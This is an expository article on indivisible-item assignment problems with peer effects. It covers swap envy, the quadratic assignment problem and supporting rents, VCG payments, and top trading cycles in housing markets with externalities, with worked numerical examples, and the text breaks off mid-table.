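# Assigning Indivisible Items When It Matters Who Receives the Others: Peer Effects in Assignment Problems

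## How peer effects change an assignment problem

An assignment problem is the problem of deciding who should get which indivisible things, such as dormitory rooms, course seats, plots of land, or hospital shifts. Economists and theoretical computer scientists who study it call the recipients *agents* (usually people, sometimes firms or sports teams) and the things *items*. The set of items an agent receives is her *bundle*, and a full list of who receives what is an *assignment*, or allocation. In the standard version of the problem, each agent cares only about her own item.

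That assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but it is often false. A nurse may not mind the late shift if a friend works it too. A family that buys a plot of land cares who buys the one next door. A firm can lose money when a rival wins a licence, even though the firm's own holdings do not change. Economists call this dependence an *externality*. It is also called a *peer effect* when an agent's utility (a number representing how well off she is) depends on which other agents receive which items.

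### The standard problem and its goals

In the simplest standard problem each agent receives exactly one item. Researchers call this house allocation, though the "houses" can be many things. Hosseini, Roy and Sethia (2025), in *Fair Societies*, mention donor organs, course seats and public housing; the examples in *The Cost and Complexity of Minimizing Envy in House Allocation* (2024) include servers for clients and offices for employees. Write $\pi$ for an assignment, $\pi(i)$ for the item that agent $i$ receives, and $v_i(x)$ for the value that $i$ places on item $x$. Then $i$'s utility is just

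$$U_i(\pi) = v_i(\pi(i)).$$

Social welfare is the sum of all agents' utilities, $\sum_i U_i(\pi)$. This sum is only meaningful if a utility of 3 means about the same for one agent as for another, which is a strong assumption. Pareto optimality needs no common scale. An assignment is Pareto optimal if no other assignment makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Any assignment that maximises welfare is Pareto optimal, because making one agent better off and nobody worse off would raise the sum. *Algorithms for Stable Roommate with Externalities* (2025) notes that the welfare-maximising assignments are a strict subset of the Pareto optimal ones, so a Pareto optimal assignment may not maximise welfare.

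In the standard problem, an assignment is envy-free if no agent prefers another agent's item to her own. This is hard to satisfy when there are exactly as many items as agents. Every item is then assigned, so an agent without envy must hold one of her favourites, and an envy-free assignment exists only if all agents can have a favourite at once.

Strategyproofness is a property of the procedure that picks the assignment. Suppose the procedure $f$ takes everyone's reported values $v$ and returns an assignment. It is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting:

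$$U_i(f(v_i, v_{-i})) \ge U_i(f(v_i', v_{-i}))$$

for every agent $i$, every true $v_i$, every false report $v_i'$ and all reports $v_{-i}$ of the other agents.

These goals conflict even when agents care only about their own items. *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation* (2020) proves that, with three or more agents, no procedure, with or without lotteries, can be strategyproof and envy-free and also give each agent her favourite whenever all the favourites are different. The last condition seems minimal. Since the theorem does not involve peer effects, they are not the cause of every impossibility in this subject.

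### Four nurses, two shifts

A ward has two early slots and two late slots, and four nurses to fill them. They value the shifts as follows.

| Nurse | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

We first assume that the nurses care only about their shifts, not their colleagues. A and C prefer early, B prefers late, and D is indifferent. Putting A and C on early and B and D on late gives every nurse the best shift she could have, for a total of 3 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 9. This roster, written AC/BD with the early pair first, has the highest welfare and is Pareto optimal, and no nurse envies another.

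Now suppose that A and B are friends, and each gains 2 if they share a shift. The table lists all six possible rosters, and the nurses' columns include this gain.

| Roster (early/late) | A | B | C | D | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB/CD | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AC/BD | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| AD/BC | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| BC/AD | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
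| BD/AC | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| CD/AB | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

The best roster is now CD/AB, with a total of 12. A works the shift she likes less, but her utility rises from 3 to 2 + 2 = 4. B's rises from 3 to 5, and C's and D's don't change. AC/BD is no longer the best roster or even Pareto optimal, since moving to CD/AB helps two nurses and hurts none. AB/CD is Pareto optimal, although its total is only 8. A gets 5 there, more than in any other roster, so any change would make her worse off.

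That 5 also gives A a reason to misreport her preferences. Suppose a manager collects reports and picks the roster with the highest reported total. If everyone is honest, the manager picks CD/AB and A gets 4. But if A claims that the early shift is worth 8 to her and B's company 4, the reported total is 15 for AB/CD and 14 for both AC/BD and CD/AB. The manager then picks AB/CD, which raises A's true utility to 5 and lowers true welfare from 12 to 8.

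People can exaggerate in the standard problem too, whenever two of them want the same item. The friendship gives A a second thing to exaggerate, and here she has to inflate both her value for the early shift and the bonus to get AB/CD. If she inflates only her value for the shift, AC/BD stays ahead of AB/CD, and if she inflates only the bonus, CD/AB stays ahead of it. *Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* (Hosseini, Narang and Roy, 2024) proved that when students report arbitrary values for rooms and for roommates, no strategyproof procedure can guarantee any positive fraction of the best possible welfare. Even serial dictatorship, in which agents pick items in turn, gets harder to play, because a nurse whose friend picks later has to guess what the friend will do.

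### Envy as a wish to change places

In AC/BD, where the friendship applies, A has no reason to envy anyone if she compares only the items. Her early slot is worth 3 to her, and a late slot is worth 2.

Yet A would prefer to swap slots with D, because she would then work late with B, for a utility of 4. If she swapped with B instead, B would move to the early slot and A would work late with D, for a utility of 2. So A envies D but not B even though B and D hold identical items, a pattern that no comparison of items alone can reproduce.

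In CD/AB, comparing items alone is wrong in the opposite direction. A has a late slot and values early slots more, so by items alone she envies both C and D. But swapping with either would separate her from B and lower her value from 4 to 3, so she does not want to move.

*Fairness and externalities* (Velez, 2016) traces the repair to the economist Duncan Foley, who proposed in 1967 to "ask each person to imagine changing places with every other" and to call an allocation equitable if nobody is willing to change. In 1974 Hal Varian reduced this to the familiar comparison of items. The two tests are equivalent when there are no externalities, because changing places with someone then means taking her items. With externalities they can give different answers, and only Foley's original test still makes sense.

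Formally, let $\pi^{i \leftrightarrow j}$ be the assignment in which $i$ and $j$ exchange everything they hold while everybody else stays put. Agent $i$ has *swap envy* toward $j$ if

$$U_i(\pi^{i \leftrightarrow j}) > U_i(\pi).$$

An assignment is envy-free in this sense if no agent has swap envy toward any other. If $U_i$ depends only on $i$'s own item, the inequality reduces to $v_i(\pi(j)) > v_i(\pi(i))$, the standard definition of envy. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) already treats the swap version as standard for problems with externalities.

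CD/AB passes. A would drop from 4 to 3 by changing places with C or D, B would drop from 5 to 0, and C would drop from 2 to 0 by going late. D would have 1 either way. (A swap within a shift changes nothing for anyone.)

The definition compares an agent's utility only with her own utility under other assignments, so unlike social welfare it doesn't need a common scale across agents. It doesn't cover gains from swaps between other agents. In AC/BD, for example, nurse B has no swap envy, but she would gain 2 if A and D changed places. Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang, in *Externalities in Cake Cutting* (2013), define a stronger condition, swap stability, under which no agent gains when any two agents exchange what they hold, whether or not she is one of them. CD/AB also satisfies this condition.

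Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed a rival to the swap test, in which agent $i$ compares a world where everyone has what $i$ has with a world where everyone has what $j$ has. For the nurses, this would mean giving all four the same slot, though the ward has only two slots per shift. Velez objects that agents would have to rank allocations that cannot occur, and argues for the swap test partly on grounds of equal opportunity, because one can picture all the bundles laid out on a table and each agent choosing her own.

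That argument depends on Velez's assumption that externalities are anonymous, meaning that an agent does not care how the *other* agents shuffle their bundles among themselves. The nurses violate this assumption. For A, a late slot is worth 4 or 2 depending on who has the other late slot, so "choose a late slot" is not a well-defined offer. The swap test still checks whether an agent would trade places with another, but in such cases that intuitive meaning is the only justification for using it.

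An envy-free assignment does not always exist. If two agents both want the only item, the one who doesn't get it will envy the other. Later work therefore uses weaker standards such as EF1 and EFX, which require envy to disappear when a single item is disregarded.

### Four structures of peer effect

In principle, an agent's utility could be any function of the whole assignment. Ten nurses can be assigned to ten distinct slots in 3,628,800 ways, which is too many for each nurse to value individually. Researchers therefore assume that utility functions have some structure, and what they can prove depends heavily on the structure they choose.

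**Peers who share the same item.** Gan, Li and Li (2020), in *Fair Resource Sharing with Externailties*, study items that several agents can use together, up to a capacity. Agent $i$ has a value $v_i(x)$ for each item and a value $e_{ij}$ for sharing with agent $j$, and her utility is

$$U_i(\pi) = v_i(\pi(i)) + \sum_{j \ne i:\ \pi(j) = \pi(i)} e_{ij}.$$

This fits dormitory rooms, project teams and group activities. It also fits the nurses if we treat each shift as a single item with capacity two and set $e_{AB} = e_{BA} = 2$.

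The formula adds the two values, which assumes that good company can make up for a bad item. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that this always holds for rooms, because a student who needs to be close to classes may get little from living with a friend at the far end of campus. Their alternative is to take the smaller of the two values, so a student needs both a decent room and a decent roommate.

**Peers on adjacent items.** Here each agent has an item to herself but cares who is next to it. Elkind, Tsang and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Your Friends Close*, had in mind a village that hands out building plots to buyers who want to live near siblings and friends. They draw a graph in which two plots are joined if they share a border, and add a bonus $\varphi_{ij} \ge 0$ for each friend next door:

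$$U_i(\pi) = v_i(\pi(i)) + \sum_{j \in F_i} \varphi_{ij} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\pi(i) \text{ and } \pi(j) \text{ are adjacent}],$$

where $F_i$ is the set of $i$'s friends and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The nurses' problem also fits this form if each nurse gets her own slot, the two early slots count as neighbours, and so do the two late ones. On a map of plots, though, neighbourhoods can overlap. On a straight road, the buyer in the middle has a neighbour on each side, but those two are not neighbours of each other, so the village does not divide into separate groups as a ward divides into shifts.

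**Anyone who receives an item.** Sometimes sharing and adjacency have nothing to do with it, and what matters is simply who ends up with what. Under *additive externalities*, agent $i$ has a value $V_i(j, x)$ for the event that agent $j$ receives item $x$, and adds these up over the whole assignment:

$$U_i(\pi) = \sum_{j} \sum_{x \in \pi_j} V_i(j, x),$$

where $\pi_j$ is $j$'s bundle, which can hold any number of items. The case $j = i$ covers what $i$ receives herself. Values can be negative, and an item can be a *chore*, something that $i$ would rather see in another agent's hands than in her own.

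Aziz and colleagues give the example of a sports draft, in which a team suffers when a strong player goes to a competitor. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (Connor, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of exclusive licences and patents among competing firms, and of research grants, where an academic may gain from a collaborator's award and lose from a competitor's. Another of its examples is a dormitory that distributes new equipment, where a student can use whatever her roommate gets.

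The dormitory example differs from room sharing. Additive externalities can express "I gain if my roommate gets the fridge", because the two already live together, but they cannot express "I gain if B becomes my roommate". The nurse example shows why. Any roster and its mirror image, in which every nurse works the opposite shift, together contain each pairing of a nurse with a shift exactly once. Under the additive formula, A's utilities in the two rosters must therefore add up to the same number whichever roster one starts from. But they add up to 5 + 4 = 9 for the two rosters that put A with B, and to 3 + 2 = 5 for every other mirror-image pair.

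Additivity buys a much simpler kind of envy in return. When $i$ and $j$ exchange bundles, everyone else's items contribute the same to $i$'s utility before and after, and so they cancel. Write $V_i(j, S)$ for the sum of $V_i(j, x)$ over the items in a bundle $S$. Then $i$ has swap envy toward $j$ exactly when

$$V_i(i, \pi_j) + V_i(j, \pi_i) > V_i(i, \pi_i) + V_i(j, \pi_j).$$

Only two bundles appear. Nurse A's envy of D, by contrast, turned entirely on where B was.

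**Headcounts alone.** In a crowded class it may not matter who the other students are, only how many there are. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2023), in *Fair Congested Assignment Problem*, let each agent care about two things, the post $a$ she goes to and the number $s_a$ of agents there, herself included:

$$U_i(\pi) = u_i(a, s_a), \quad \text{with } u_i \text{ strictly decreasing in } s_a.$$

Agents' preferences are otherwise unrestricted. For example, parents may differ in whether they would accept a much larger class for a better school. The structure fits students in schools, patients in hospitals, workers in shared offices and jobs on computer servers. In a variant, agents have different weights, and preferences depend on the total weight at a post.

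Swapping two agents of equal weight does not change the headcount at any post, so an agent who envies one person at a post envies everyone there. The pattern in which A envies D but not B therefore cannot arise. This structure matters only where headcounts can vary, so it would have no effect on the nurses' ward, where every roster has exactly two nurses on each shift.

### Why the best assignment can be hard to find

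Without peer effects, maximising welfare is a maximum-weight matching problem, which standard methods solve quickly. Each agent is connected to each item by a line labelled with the agent's value for that item. The task is to choose the set of lines that uses every agent and every item once and has the largest total. With peer effects, the labels are no longer fixed. The label on the line from A to a late slot is 4 if B is on the late shift and 2 if not.

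Many problems of this kind are NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. This question, known as P versus NP, was still open in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

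Elkind, Tsang and colleagues proved that maximising welfare with friends on adjacent plots is NP-hard, even if every plot is worth the same to everyone and all friendships are worth the same too. Fairness fares no better. Gan and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard just to decide whether an assignment without swap envy exists when agents share items, and two items that nobody values for their own sake are enough to make it so. In the standard problem, a computer can find an envy-free assignment efficiently if there is one. (Some standard problems are hard as well: as Hosseini and colleagues note, minimising the *number* of envious agents is NP-hard when there are more houses than agents.)

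NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so small instances can still be solved. Four nurses can be assigned to two equal shifts in six ways, which fit in a table. Twenty nurses can be assigned in 184,756 ways, which a computer can easily check one by one, and forty in about 138 billion ways.

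## 1957: locating factories that trade with each other

When agents care only about their own items and can pay for them, prices can lead them to the best assignment without a planner. In *Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities*, Koopmans and Beckmann (1955) asked whether this still works when the items are building sites and the agents are plants that ship goods to each other. The paper, published in *Econometrica* in 1957, introduced the quadratic assignment problem, the first model on this subject in which the value of an item depends on where the other agents are.

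### Rents that sort plants onto sites

Suppose there are as many sites as plants, and each site has room for one plant. Let $a_{ki}$ be what plant $k$ earns at site $i$ before paying rent, and let $x_{ki}$ be 1 if $k$ gets $i$ and 0 if not. The linear assignment problem is to choose the $x_{ki}$ that maximise

$$\sum_{k,i} a_{ki}\, x_{ki},$$

with one site for each plant and one plant on each site. Here is a small case, with three sites along a road.

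| Plant | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Car plant | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Tyre plant | 6 | 5 | 3 |

All three plants earn most at West. The best assignment puts the steelworks at West, the tyre plant at Centre and the car plant at East, for total earnings of 25. If rents are 3 at West, 1 at Centre and 0 at East, the steelworks would keep 8 at West, 6 at Centre or 6 at East. The car plant would keep 7, 8 or 9 at the same sites, and the tyre plant 3, 4 or 3. Each plant would therefore choose the site it has in the best assignment.

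Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, gives the general argument for workers and firms, which carries over directly to plants and sites. Let $r_i$ be the rent of site $i$ and $q_k$ what plant $k$ keeps after rent. If no plant wants to move, then $q_k + r_i \ge a_{ki}$ for every plant and site, with equality at the site $k$ occupies. Any assignment uses every plant and every site once, so its total is at most $\sum_k q_k + \sum_i r_i$. The current assignment reaches that total, so no other assignment does better.

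Such rents always exist. The proof lets plants occupy fractions of sites, which turns the task into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. This program always has an optimal solution that puts whole plants on whole sites, and the variables of its "dual" program are the rents. The rents are not unique, since raising them all by the same amount changes no plant's choice of site. Each plant can choose its site using only the rents and its own earnings.

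Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I*, proved a stronger result for houses sold for money. The outcomes that supporting prices produce are exactly the core, which is the set of outcomes that no group of buyers and sellers can improve on by trading among themselves. In their example, three houses priced at \$22,000, \$20,500 and \$19,000 each attract a different buyer, and the total gain from trade is \$16,000, the maximum possible.

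### Adding freight

Now let plant $k$ ship $b_{kl}$ loads to plant $l$, and let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of moving one load from site $i$ to site $j$. The quadratic assignment problem is to maximise

$$\sum_{k,i} a_{ki}\, x_{ki} \;-\; \sum_{k,l}\sum_{i,j} b_{kl}\, c_{ij}\, x_{ki}\, x_{lj}.$$

The first sum is the same as before. In the second, the product $x_{ki}x_{lj}$ is 1 only if $k$ is at $i$ and $l$ is at $j$, so the sum gives the cost of shipping each flow of goods over the distance between its two plants' sites. These products of two variables make the problem quadratic. The same kind of product can represent pairs of nurses on a shift, or of friends on neighbouring plots, in an objective.

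In the example, the steelworks ships three loads to the car plant, and the tyre plant ships two loads to the car plant. Moving a load costs 1 between neighbouring sites and 2 between West and East. There are six possible assignments of plants to sites.

| Steelworks | Car plant | Tyre plant | Site earnings | Freight | Net total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | Centre | East | 23 | 5 | **18** |
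| West | East | Centre | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| Centre | West | East | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Centre | East | West | 22 | 7 | 15 |
| East | West | Centre | 21 | 8 | 13 |
| East | Centre | West | 21 | 5 | 16 |

The best assignment now puts the car plant in the middle, between its suppliers. It earns 2 less from the sites than the old best assignment but saves 3 in freight.

### Why no rents support any assignment

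The aim is to find rents that keep the plants in the best assignment. Each plant treats the rents, the prices of goods and the other plants' positions as fixed when it considers a move.

If the steelworks moved from West to Centre, it would earn 4 less from the site. But it would be next door to its customer, the car plant, and could sell steel at the price the car plant now pays with freight included, which is worth 3. It would lose 1 before rent, so it stays at West only if West's rent exceeds Centre's by no more than 1. If the car plant moved from Centre to West, it would earn 1 more from the site, save 3 on steel and pay 2 more for tyres, a gain of 2 before rent. It stays at Centre only if West's rent exceeds Centre's by at least 2, so no pair of rents keeps both plants where they are.

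Both plants count the same saving. Each expects to end up beside the other and save all the freight between them, but if they swapped sites they would be as far apart as before. The gains that any two plants expect from moving to each other's sites therefore add up to the true effect of a swap plus twice the freight on the goods they trade. Here the swap would lower the total from 18 to 13 and the freight is 3, so the expected gains add up to $-5 + 2 \times 3 = 1$. Rents can't remove this surplus, because any rent one plant saved by moving would be added to the other's rent.

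A similar sum over all possible moves covers every assignment at once. Mosler (1978), in *Zur Dezentralisierung des quadratischen Standortproblems*, derives a condition that any assignment supported by prices must meet. Mosler allows a price for every good at every site, as well as a rent for every site. If plant $k$ is at site $s(k)$ and there are $n$ sites, the condition is

$$\sum_k \Big(a_{k,s(k)} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_{ki}\Big) \;\ge\; \text{total freight}.$$

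This is because a plant that would not gain by moving earns at least as much at its own site as it would on average across all sites. Summing this comparison over all plants cancels the rents, because every site appears equally often on both sides. The prices of goods also cancel in the averages, since at any given site the seller would receive what the buyer would pay. But at the actual sites the buyer pays the seller's price plus freight, so the freight remains.

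In the example, average site earnings add up to 22. The best assignment exceeds that total by 1 and has a freight bill of 5. The assignment with the highest site earnings exceeds it by 3 and has a freight bill of 8. The other four don't exceed it, so no prices support any of the six assignments. If every site is equally good for every plant, all assignments have the same site earnings, and no prices can support an assignment with positive freight.

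According to Mosler, Koopmans and Beckmann held that supporting prices never exist, and drew grave conclusions about any market system with costly transport. That was too sweeping, since Dennis Heffley and John Hartwick both gave examples in which such prices do exist. In the 1970s Heffley also traced the negative result to a special choice of numbers in the objective. Mosler showed that supporting prices exist if each plant at least breaks even at its assigned site after paying freight on its inputs, and if moving to another site would be no better for it than staying put and hauling its entire output there. Prices can therefore work if sites differ a lot and freight is cheap. But they can easily fail, as Mosler showed by taking the table of gains from Shapley and Shubik's housing example and adding trade between the parties, after which supporting prices no longer existed.

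The negative result does hold in general when sites don't differ. A 1978 theorem by David Starrett shows that, with any finite number of firms, consumers and locations, no competitive equilibrium involves any transport if space is homogeneous, transport is costly and people always want a little more of something. Ottaviano and Thisse (2004), in *New Economic Geography*, illustrate this with one firm and one consumer who trade with each other and must occupy different sites. Their incentives to move add up to twice the transport costs, so at least one of them wants to move.

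### If plants expect others to move

Everything above assumes that each plant takes the others' positions, and the prices that go with them, as fixed. Ottaviano and Thisse defend this assumption as the essence of competitive markets, whose theory excludes firms that consider their own effect on prices and land rents. But the assumption is odd when each site holds only one plant, because a plant can't move to an occupied site unless the occupant leaves.

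Suppose instead that each plant expects to swap places with the occupant of the location it moves to. The steelworks then expects to lose 4 by moving to Centre, since the car plant would move to West and be no closer. The car plant expects to lose 1 by moving to West. Rents of 4 for West, 2.5 for Centre and 0 for East then keep all three plants where they are. In general, the gains two plants expect from a swap now add up to its true effect, which can't be positive in the best assignment. The rent difference needed to stop one plant from swapping therefore never contradicts the difference needed to stop the other. Conditions involving three or more plants can still conflict.

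This fix requires each plant to predict which plants would go where, and knowing the rents and its own earnings is no longer enough for that. An evicted plant might also evict a third one instead of taking the vacant site. Mosler remarks that displacing one firm in principle causes all of them to be reassigned, which leads away from ordinary prices and into game theory.

Mosler also offers a remedy that keeps price-taking behaviour, in which an authority taxes away the profit from every tempting move and covers any losses that plants make at their assigned sites. The authority has to know the best assignment before it can set the taxes. (Relocation costs can do the same job if they exceed the gains from moving, which Mosler thinks is often why real firms stay put.)

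### Finding the best assignment

The quadratic problem is NP-hard, as one of Mosler's examples shows. All sites are equally good, and each plant ships to the next, with the last shipping back to the first. Total freight is then the length of a round trip through the sites, so minimising it is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. Even a rough answer is hard to guarantee if freight rates can be arbitrary. If some routes are cheap and all others are enormously expensive, a fast method that always came within a fixed factor, such as 100, of the lowest freight bill would reveal whether a round trip on cheap routes exists. Deciding that is also NP-hard.

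Exact methods use bounds to avoid checking every assignment. Lawler (1963), in *The Quadratic Assignment Problem*, rewrote the problem as a linear assignment problem with extra constraints and built an algorithm on a lower bound for the cost. If the bound shows that no completion of a partial assignment can improve on the best solution found so far, the computer can skip them all.

The size of problems that can be solved exactly has grown slowly. In *Solving Challenging Large Scale QAPs* (2021), Koichi Fujii and colleagues reported the first exact solutions of two standard test problems with 30 and 42 plants, using software that can run on more than 100,000 processor cores. Their next target was a problem with 50 plants. A problem's structure matters as much as its size. In 2012, Matteo Fischetti, Michele Monaci and Domenico Salvagnin solved a highly symmetric problem with 128 plants in seconds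 on one PC. Burkard, Çela and colleagues identified simple special cases of the Koopmans–Beckmann problem whose optimal solution can be written down explicitly.

### Payments that depend on the whole assignment

An authority may not know the numbers either, and firms have reasons to misstate them. *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite, 2023) designs payments for this case. Its main example is a regulator who assigns pieces of radio spectrum to telecom firms whose signals interfere with each other.

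In their model, buyer $i$ matched with object $j$ gets a value $u_{ij}$, pays the seller's cost $v_{ij}$, and suffers a harm $c_{ij}^{pq}$ if buyer $p$ gets object $q$. With $z_{ij} = 1$ if $i$ gets $j$, buyer $i$'s surplus is

$$g_i(z) = \sum_j \Big[u_{ij} - v_{ij} - \sum_{p \ne i}\sum_{q \ne j} c_{ij}^{pq}\, z_{pq}\Big] z_{ij}.$$

This is more general than freight, because the harm doesn't have to be a flow times a distance. All three quantities also depend on an unknown state of the world, such as whether a net neutrality law passes, and each buyer has a private signal about that state.

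Leave the signals aside for a moment. The regulator asks for values and harms, picks the assignment $z^*$ with the highest total surplus, and charges buyer $i$

$$t_i = \max_{z:\ i \text{ gets nothing}} \sum_{k \ne i} g_k(z) \;-\; \sum_{k \ne i} g_k(z^*).$$

This is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each buyer for the loss its presence causes the others. The first term doesn't depend on $i$'s report, so after paying, $i$ has the total surplus minus a constant. Buyer $i$ can't do better than report truthfully, which lets the regulator maximise the true total, so the procedure is strategyproof. No buyer loses by taking part, and the regulator never pays out money.

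This fails when buyers have signals, because a buyer's estimate of its own value depends on what the others know. Daddario and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage in which buyers report their signals. Each buyer receives a reward that depends on how well its reported signal predicts the other buyers' reports, and large enough rewards make it worthwhile to report honestly. The regulator publishes the resulting probabilities of the states before the VCG stage.

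The result depends on several conditions. Everyone must know the joint probabilities of states and signals, and different signals must imply different beliefs about the others' signals. Sellers' costs must be public. Peer effects can only be harmful, which excludes friendships, and a buyer who gets no object suffers no harm, which excludes a firm that loses money because a rival wins a licence. The first-stage rewards can also leave the regulator with a deficit, though it shrinks to zero as the market grows if the signals are independent given the state. The regulator must also solve a quadratic assignment problem exactly, then solve another for each buyer, with that buyer left out.

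The three plants show how these payments differ from rents. Suppose the car plant pays all the freight, and could replace a missing supplier with one that delivers anywhere at the same price. Without the steelworks, the other two plants could make 13. In the best assignment they make $9 + 3 - 5 = 7$, so the steelworks pays 6. By the same calculation, each of the other plants pays 2.

Charging 6 for West and 2 each for Centre and East would fail as rents, because West would cost 4 more than Centre and the steelworks would stay at West only if the difference were at most 1. Under the VCG rule, however, the steelworks cannot take Centre for 2 while the car plant stays there. If its report put it at Centre, the regulator would rearrange the other two plants as well as possible, they would make 8 together, and the steelworks would pay 5. At East it would pay 3. After payment it keeps 5 at West,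 2 at Centre and 3 at East, so it would not gain by moving. Centre thus costs the steelworks 5 and the car plant 2, whereas a single list of rents would charge both the same price for it. Without freight, the VCG payments would be 1 for West and 0 for the other two sites, and charging them as rents would support the best assignment, with some ties.

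## 1974 to now: exchanging houses when owners care about each other's

Rents, taxes and VCG payments all require money. In 1974 Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf described a market where people can only barter. Each owner starts and ends with one house, and ranks all the houses from best to worst.

A group of owners *blocks* an assignment if they could trade their own houses among themselves in a way that makes at least one of them better off and none of them worse off. A blocked assignment is not in the core.

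### Top trading cycles

According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), the mathematician David Gale invented a procedure that finds a core assignment and suggested it to Scarf at one of Scarf's early presentations of the model. In this procedure, called top trading cycles (TTC), each owner points at the owner of her favourite house. If you follow the pointing from owner to owner, you eventually return to someone you have already passed, so there is always at least one cycle. (An owner who likes her own house best points at herself, which counts as a cycle.) Everyone in a cycle takes the house of the owner she points at and leaves. The remaining owners repeat the process with the remaining houses until everyone has left.

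Suppose Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan own houses a, b, c and d.

| Owner | Owns | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | a | b, c, a, d |
| Bob | b | a, c, b, d |
| Cat | c | a, d, c, b |
| Dan | d | b, c, a, d |

In the first round Ann and Dan point at Bob, while Bob and Cat point at Ann. Ann and Bob form a cycle, so they swap houses and leave. Cat and Dan now prefer each other's houses to their own, so they swap too.

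No group can block this result. Ann and Bob have their favourite houses. Cat would rather have house a, but a group can only give it to her if Ann joins, and Ann will only join if she still gets house b. That requires Bob, who will only join if he still gets house a. Dan can't get house b for the same reason. The same argument applies to each round in larger markets, because an owner can only do better with a house assigned in an earlier round, and the people in that cycle have no reason to give it up.

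An owner also can't gain by lying about her preferences. The cycles that form before she leaves don't include her, so they would form whatever she reported. She can therefore only get one of the houses that remain when she leaves, and an honest report gives her the best of them.

*Core and Top Trading Cycles in a Market with Indivisible Goods* (Hong and Park, 2017) reviews what economists have proved about TTC when rankings have no ties. Alvin Roth and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1977 that TTC's result is the only assignment in the core. In 1994 Jinpeng Ma showed that TTC is the only procedure that is strategyproof and Pareto optimal and never gives an owner a worse house than the one she brought.

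### Caring who moves into one's own house

These guarantees fail when owners care about each other's houses. Saglam and Mumcu (2007) showed in *The core of a housing market with externalities* that the core can then be empty or contain several assignments.

The core can be empty even when owners care only about which house they get and who gets theirs. Klaus and Meo (2023) study this case in *The core for housing markets with limited externalities*. It describes people who exchange holiday homes, since they get their own home back afterwards. It may also describe kidney exchange, where a donor might care who receives the kidney.

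In one of their examples, which I have set among three holiday-home owners, each owner adds the value of the home she visits to the value of the guest she hosts. Eva values visiting Gus's home at 3 and Finn's at 1, and hosting Gus at 2 and Finn at 1. Finn values visiting Eva's home at 5 and Gus's at 1, and hosting Gus at 1 and Eva at −2. Gus values visiting Eva's home at 1 and Finn's at −2, and hosting Finn at 5 and Eva at 1. Staying at home is worth 0.

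| Exchange | Eva | Finn | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exchanges | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eva and Finn swap | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Eva and Gus swap | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Finn and Gus swap | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Eva to Gus's, Gus to Finn's, Finn to Eva's | 4 | 6 | −1 |
| Eva to Finn's, Finn to Gus's, Gus to Eva's | 3 | −1 | 6 |

If Eva and Finn plan to swap, Eva and Gus can both do better together. If Eva and Gus plan to swap, Gus and Finn can both do better together. If Gus and Finn plan to swap, Finn and Eva can both do better together. Each three-way exchange leaves someone at −1, and that person would rather stay at home, so the core is empty. If the three cared only about homes, Eva and Gus would point at each other and swap, and no group could block it. Here, Gus would abandon that swap because he wants Finn as a guest.

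Klaus and Meo proved that the core is nonempty for any number of owners if every owner puts the home first, meaning that she considers the guest only when choosing between exchanges that send her to the same home. TTC, run on the rankings of homes alone, then finds a core assignment. To see why, suppose a group could block it. If every member visited the same home as before, every member would also receive the same guest, and nobody would gain. So someone must get a better home while nobody gets a worse one, which is impossible after TTC. The theorem also holds if every owner puts the guest first, with owners pointing at the guests they want.

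Owners might plausibly put the home first if the homes differ greatly and the guests are all tolerable, but most would accept a slightly smaller flat to avoid a guest who might wreck their own. If owners trade off the two concerns, the core can be empty with four or more owners, even if everyone finds every home and every guest better than nothing. Aziz and Lee, whose results Klaus and Meo summarise, proved that deciding whether a core assignment exists is NP-hard in general. Klaus and Meo left open whether one always exists when some owners put the home first and others the guest. They found that it does with three owners, but for four they could neither prove this nor find a counterexample.

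### What the outsiders do

Holiday-home owners who break away as a group know everything that matters to them, because their homes and guests all come from within the group. This is not true when owners care about houses that outsiders hold. *Housing Market Models with Consumption Externalities* (Graziano, Meo and Yannelis, 2018) describes, as an example, an earthquake in central Italy after which the authorities gave wooden houses to homeless residents. They considered residents' requests and tried to recreate the social structure of the destroyed villages, instead of drawing lots as in the past.

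In the example with Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan, suppose that a, b and c are on one street and d is across town. Ann and Bob still care most about their own houses, but given the house they get, they would rather not have Dan on their street because he plays the drums. TTC puts Dan in c, on the same street as a and b.

Ann and Bob could try to block this by breaking away and swapping with each other, as they do now. Whether they gain depends on whether Cat and Dan still swap, which the definition of blocking doesn't specify. Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi, in *Strategy Proofness and Coalitional Stability in Assignment Problems with Externalities*, compare four assumptions about what a breakaway group expects the others to do.

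| Assumption | What the group expects of outsiders | Core in the example |
|---|---|---|
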